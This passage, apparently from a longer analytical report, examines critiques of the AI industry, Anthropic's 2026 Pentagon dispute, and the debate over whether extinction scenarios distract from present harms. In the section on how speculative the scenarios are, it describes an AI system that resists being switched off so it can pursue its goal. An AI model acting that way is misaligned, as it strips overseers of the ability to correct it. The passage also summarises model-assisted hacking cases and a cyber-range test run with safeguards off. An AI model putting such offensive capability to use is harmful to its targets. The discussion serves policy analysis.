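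In a conversation transcribed in The Paepae's *AI and Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), she dates the current boom to 2012, when researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s could do new things with enough data and computing power. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, had both because they had built advertising businesses that track what people do online. In her view, AI gave those companies a second use for the data and computing power that surveillance had already funded.

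Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that academics who study modern AI depend on tech companies for resources, so the companies can influence what the public learns about their products. She compares this to the US military's hold over science during the Cold War, when dissenters risked punishment. Her departure from Google and Gebru's give the comparison some support, though both cases come from one firm.

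In an interview with TechCrunch, Whittaker described cameras that supposedly read emotions and label a passer-by as happy, sad or a liar, "right or wrong". She said companies market such systems to "those who have power over us", and she had made the same point to Congress about face recognition. As in the criticism of predictive policing, an institution acts on a doubtful record, and the person it describes has little chance to contest it.

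AI Now's reports changed in a similar way. The institute's 2018 report called for strict regulation of face recognition and of affect recognition, meaning software said to detect emotion or personality. Its 2019 report called on regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives. It also called on governments and businesses to halt face recognition in sensitive settings, as Whittaker did before Congress. *Artificial Power* (2025) dealt mainly with the AI industry's hold over the economy and public institutions, and its remedies included worker organising. This was a change of emphasis, since the 2019 report had already recommended that researchers look beyond technical fixes for bias. But it made the institute's claims harder to test, because outsiders can measure how often a product mislabels a face but have no comparable way to assess whether an industry has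 too much power.

### Small vendors and open models

Whittaker's history fits chatbots better than it fits police software. PredPol, which academics co-founded, made its forecasts from three facts about each crime and a fairly simple formula. HunchLab came from Azavea, a technology firm in Philadelphia. Neither product needed a large advertising business behind it. When the largest companies stopped selling face recognition to American police, Clearview was ready to supply it. Harmful systems can come from small vendors, and breaking up the largest companies would not remove them. Whittaker's claim about customers is better supported, because police forces bought these products regardless of who made them.

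Her history also gives too little credit to new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was a technical advance introduced in 2017. But its inventors worked at Google, which supports her point about where research happens.

Competition from freely downloadable models also makes it harder to argue that a few American companies control AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West had already answered this objection in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually 'Closed'* (2024). They accept that open models bring transparency and let others build on them, but argue that openness alone leaves power concentrated because few companies have the resources to develop and run large systems.

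That answer works for training, which remains very expensive, but less well for use. A hospital or a newspaper can adapt an open model without asking a large company's permission, so the largest firms do lose some control. The people AI is used against may gain nothing from this, because a police force can download the same model, and then no supplier can refuse the force or notice what it is doing. Open models therefore weaken the claim that a few companies control AI, but not the claim about whom it targets.

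### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the US military, and the result bears on whether companies and states act as one bloc. The company was already a major military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things.

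Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and use the models "for any lawful purpose". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and called the request common sense. If the department had no such interest, the dispute was over who decides which uses are allowed. Supporters of the institutional view consider the Pentagon's standard, legality, too weak.

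Anthropic refused, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump banned its products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations and blocked both bans, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. ABC News reported the ruling in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

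In September, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation by a vote of two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. That is a fair concern for a commander who depends on the software. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to one.

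The dispute is hard to reconcile with the view that companies and states act as a single bloc. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. More than 100 Google workers also asked their management for similar limits on military use of the company's Gemini models.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. Anthropic objected to two uses and supported the rest of its military work, including foreign intelligence. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough, an objection that better models would remove. Only its objection to domestic surveillance rested on rights and would remain as the technology improved. The designations also show that a government can punish a supplier for holding to such limits, so the limits are a fragile protection for the people under surveillance. A law against mass domestic surveillance would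 bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

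## Do extinction and terrorist scenarios distract from present harms?

Since 2023, AI ethics scholars who criticize institutional misuse have also argued that attention to extinction or terrorist scenarios reduces attention to present harms. This distraction argument began as a reply to people who feared that machines would escape human control. A version about weapons followed in 2024, and later evidence bears on the two versions differently.

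### The pause letter and DAIR's reply

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, warned of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

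The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. The paper's authors call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because they think it strings words together by probability without understanding them. Four of the authors (Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell) objected to the letter in a reply published through Gebru's institute, DAIR.

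DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Its examples, quoted by Coldewey (2023) in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, include the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. The statement calls for regulation to address these practices instead of "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". It also attacks longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important moral tasks. A passage quoted by Axbom (2023) links the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, to a vision of people colonising space and creating "trillions of digital people". The statement's argument does not involve terrorists or lone criminals.

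Despite the tone of the dispute, the two sides agreed on some points. The letter called for audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, and it raised propaganda and job losses before loss of control. The four authors endorsed some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the passage. They thought talk of digital minds made the software seem responsible for what its builders did.

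Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing someone meant only that they endorsed the cited sentence, not the whole letter. But that sentence attributed "human-competitive intelligence" to AI systems, a phrase the four authors specifically rejected, so his defence fails by his own standard. Mitchell, whose objection was about priorities, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

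### The critics of extinction warnings

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI (Goudarzi, 2023). Bender replied on Twitter that people should worry about the harms done by companies, "not abt Skynet", the rogue machine in the *Terminator* films (Fortune, 2023).

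In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, listed harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by software. They argued that AI companies' unreliable research steers regulators towards imaginary dangers, so policymakers should rely on independent scholars instead. They also said that language models cannot reason, and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question.

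Whittaker had already answered Hinton, who left Google that May to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker replied that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them, including Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She saw no evidence that AI models had "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. She argued that scenarios like Hinton's distract from the few corporations that control the technology.

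Buolamwini (2023) argued in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI*, that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so she does not object to preventing deadly uses of AI. She also challenged companies that claim to fear extinction to prove it by not releasing the tools they fear.

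She went further, writing that existing harmful systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". That doesn't follow, because a small chance of a very large harm can deserve as much effort as a certain but smaller one. This is why governments prepare for pandemics between outbreaks.

### The weapons version

In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues argued that debate about AI and national security had concentrated on whether a model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They called these risks hypothetical and said the focus on them hid military uses already under way, especially intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

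Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to the paper, these systems relied on error-prone predictions from personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll. None of them is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. The paper treats them as a precedent and points to companies that were offering foundation models for similar work. Microsoft, for example, had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon to help its computers recognise conditions on a battlefield. In 2024, then, the evidence that foundation models cause harm in targeting was still indirect. The Pentagon later used Claude for intelligence analysis, which supports the prediction that commercial models would enter military work, but not the claim that they would choose targets badly.

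Khlaaf and her co-authors also argued that fear of CBRN weapons had led to poorly targeted rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They objected that almost no existing model reached the general threshold, that developers could match a large model's abilities with less computing power, and that the reporting requirement did not cover current military uses. They wanted limits on the personal data in training sets instead, because a model trained on civilians' personal data can help an army find them.

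The objection about military uses is the strongest, because no threshold based on computing power can distinguish a model that drafts emails from one that draws up target lists. Setting the threshold above the level of today's models may be deliberate, since its purpose is to catch future ones. It is less clear that the CBRN focus caused the omission of military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, which suggests that governments simply avoid binding their own armed forces. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not produce rules on military AI either.

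### The argument in premises

Combining the two versions gives an argument with four premises:

1. AI already causes serious harm, and institutions are responsible for much of it.
2. Extinction and terrorist scenarios are speculative.
3. Attention to these scenarios reduces attention to present harms.
4. AI companies benefit from the shift.

The conclusion is that policymakers should turn from extinction and terrorist scenarios to present harms. The wrongful arrests and policing records already discussed support the claim that institutions do serious harm with AI, but individuals do some of the harm too. Deepfake pornography, which Hanna and Bender include in their list, is often made by one person with a grudge and a free app. A policy devoted wholly to present harms would still have to deal with lone malicious actors.

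### How speculative are the scenarios?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways AI could lead to catastrophe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In one, people use AI to build weapons or cause a disaster by accident. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. The evidence on deliberate attacks has changed a lot since 2023, particularly for hacking.

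In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Hanna and Bender's comparison with a Magic 8 Ball cannot explain these results.

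The result is evidence of capability, though, not of an attack. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A lone criminal would have to get past the safeguards and then human defenders, while a government with privileged access to a model might face only the defenders.

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In early 2024, RAND, a US research institute, reported that teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone, so Khlaaf and her colleagues could fairly call the threat "hypothetical" when they wrote. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together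 resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The novices with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. "Unproven" is a better word for this risk than "hypothetical", because researchers can measure it and their results may change with each new model.

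Actual misuse looks different again when sorted by who did it:

- **Individuals.** In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives.
- **Criminals.** In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.
- **State-backed hackers.** In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them.
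- **Police and armed forces.** The known cases include the wrongful arrests in the United States and the Israeli targeting systems.

Lone actors do misuse AI, but none of these cases involved a CBRN weapon, and the more skilled groups attempted more. The list is also lopsided because Anthropic can monitor its own customers, but nobody outside an army can count its mistaken targets, and no company can see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The cases therefore cannot show whether individuals or states do more harm.

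Extinction remains more speculative, because no experiment can measure its probability. Whittaker's point about consciousness does not answer the fear Swoboda and colleagues describe, which is that a capable system with a badly specified goal would resist being switched off because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. The system would not need to feel anything to act this way. Her point about unplugging servers is a better reply for systems that people can still monitor, but it assumes that someone notices the problem in time.

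### Does attention to them crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

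In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument held for public opinion, they should have cared less about those harms. People in every group of the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some large differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the *P* value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. These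 results count against a consistent distraction effect on opinion, though a small effect could still exist.

Buolamwini's claim was about resources and legislation, which these experiments did not measure. A survey respondent can be very worried about every risk at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets. The experiments also could not reproduce the effect of years of coverage with five headlines.

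Swoboda and his co-authors found little sign that talk of extinction had distracted politicians from present harms. They pointed out that Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cited evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, had held up or grown as talk of extinction spread. All seven authors have posts at European universities or military academies, and one of them, Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That affiliation is a reason to check the argument closely, but the legislative examples are public record.

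The examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received without the extinction debate. After his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots, a present concern, so California's lawmakers evidently addressed both.

The authors concede some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do nothing about a system that escapes control. The claim that one set of harms crowds out the other is most plausible when a single body must choose its subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave weapons a chapter and police surveillance none. The claim is least plausible when one rule would address both sets of harms, such as the liability that the pause letter requested and Gebru also wants.

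### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

In October 2026, after receiving a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, Gebru repeated the charge against the companies. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her saying that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

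Recent events gave Gebru's argument some support. *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with her by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29, after weeks of public warnings from AI executives about their own products. Voluntary standards are a form of self-regulation, and warnings about all-powerful machines can also serve as advertising.

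But a company's motive for a warning does not make the warning false. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating those dangers would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

Also, many of the people giving these warnings don't run AI companies. In October 2026, former AI lab researchers told a New York City hearing that humanity may lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Former employees have no obvious interest in selling the product, though they can have other motives, such as loyalty to a cause.

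Gebru's charge is more useful for judging proposed rules than for judging predictions. An executive who warns of extinction and then asks for voluntary standards risks little harm to the company. The Future of Life Institute gave the same warning but asked for a binding pause, which would hurt AI companies a great deal.

### When present harms feed catastrophic risk

A paper cited in the pause letter's footnotes connects the present harms and catastrophic risks that the distraction argument treats as competitors. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use could worsen existing threats to humanity by influencing decisions about issues like climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," Dori-Hacohen told Reuters. She was also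 unhappy that the letter cited her work.

Military AI links present harms to catastrophic risks. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often recommended escalating a conflict, and they warn that the same tendency could be disastrous between nuclear-armed states. When a targeting system kills civilians because of bad data, an institution is causing harm now, and a similar system could cause a catastrophe if it misread a nuclear rival's movements. Testing before deployment, traceable data and commanders who can question the output are remedies for both.

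Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, and her policy group took the position in 2023 that both present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" warrant urgent attention, according to VentureBeat.
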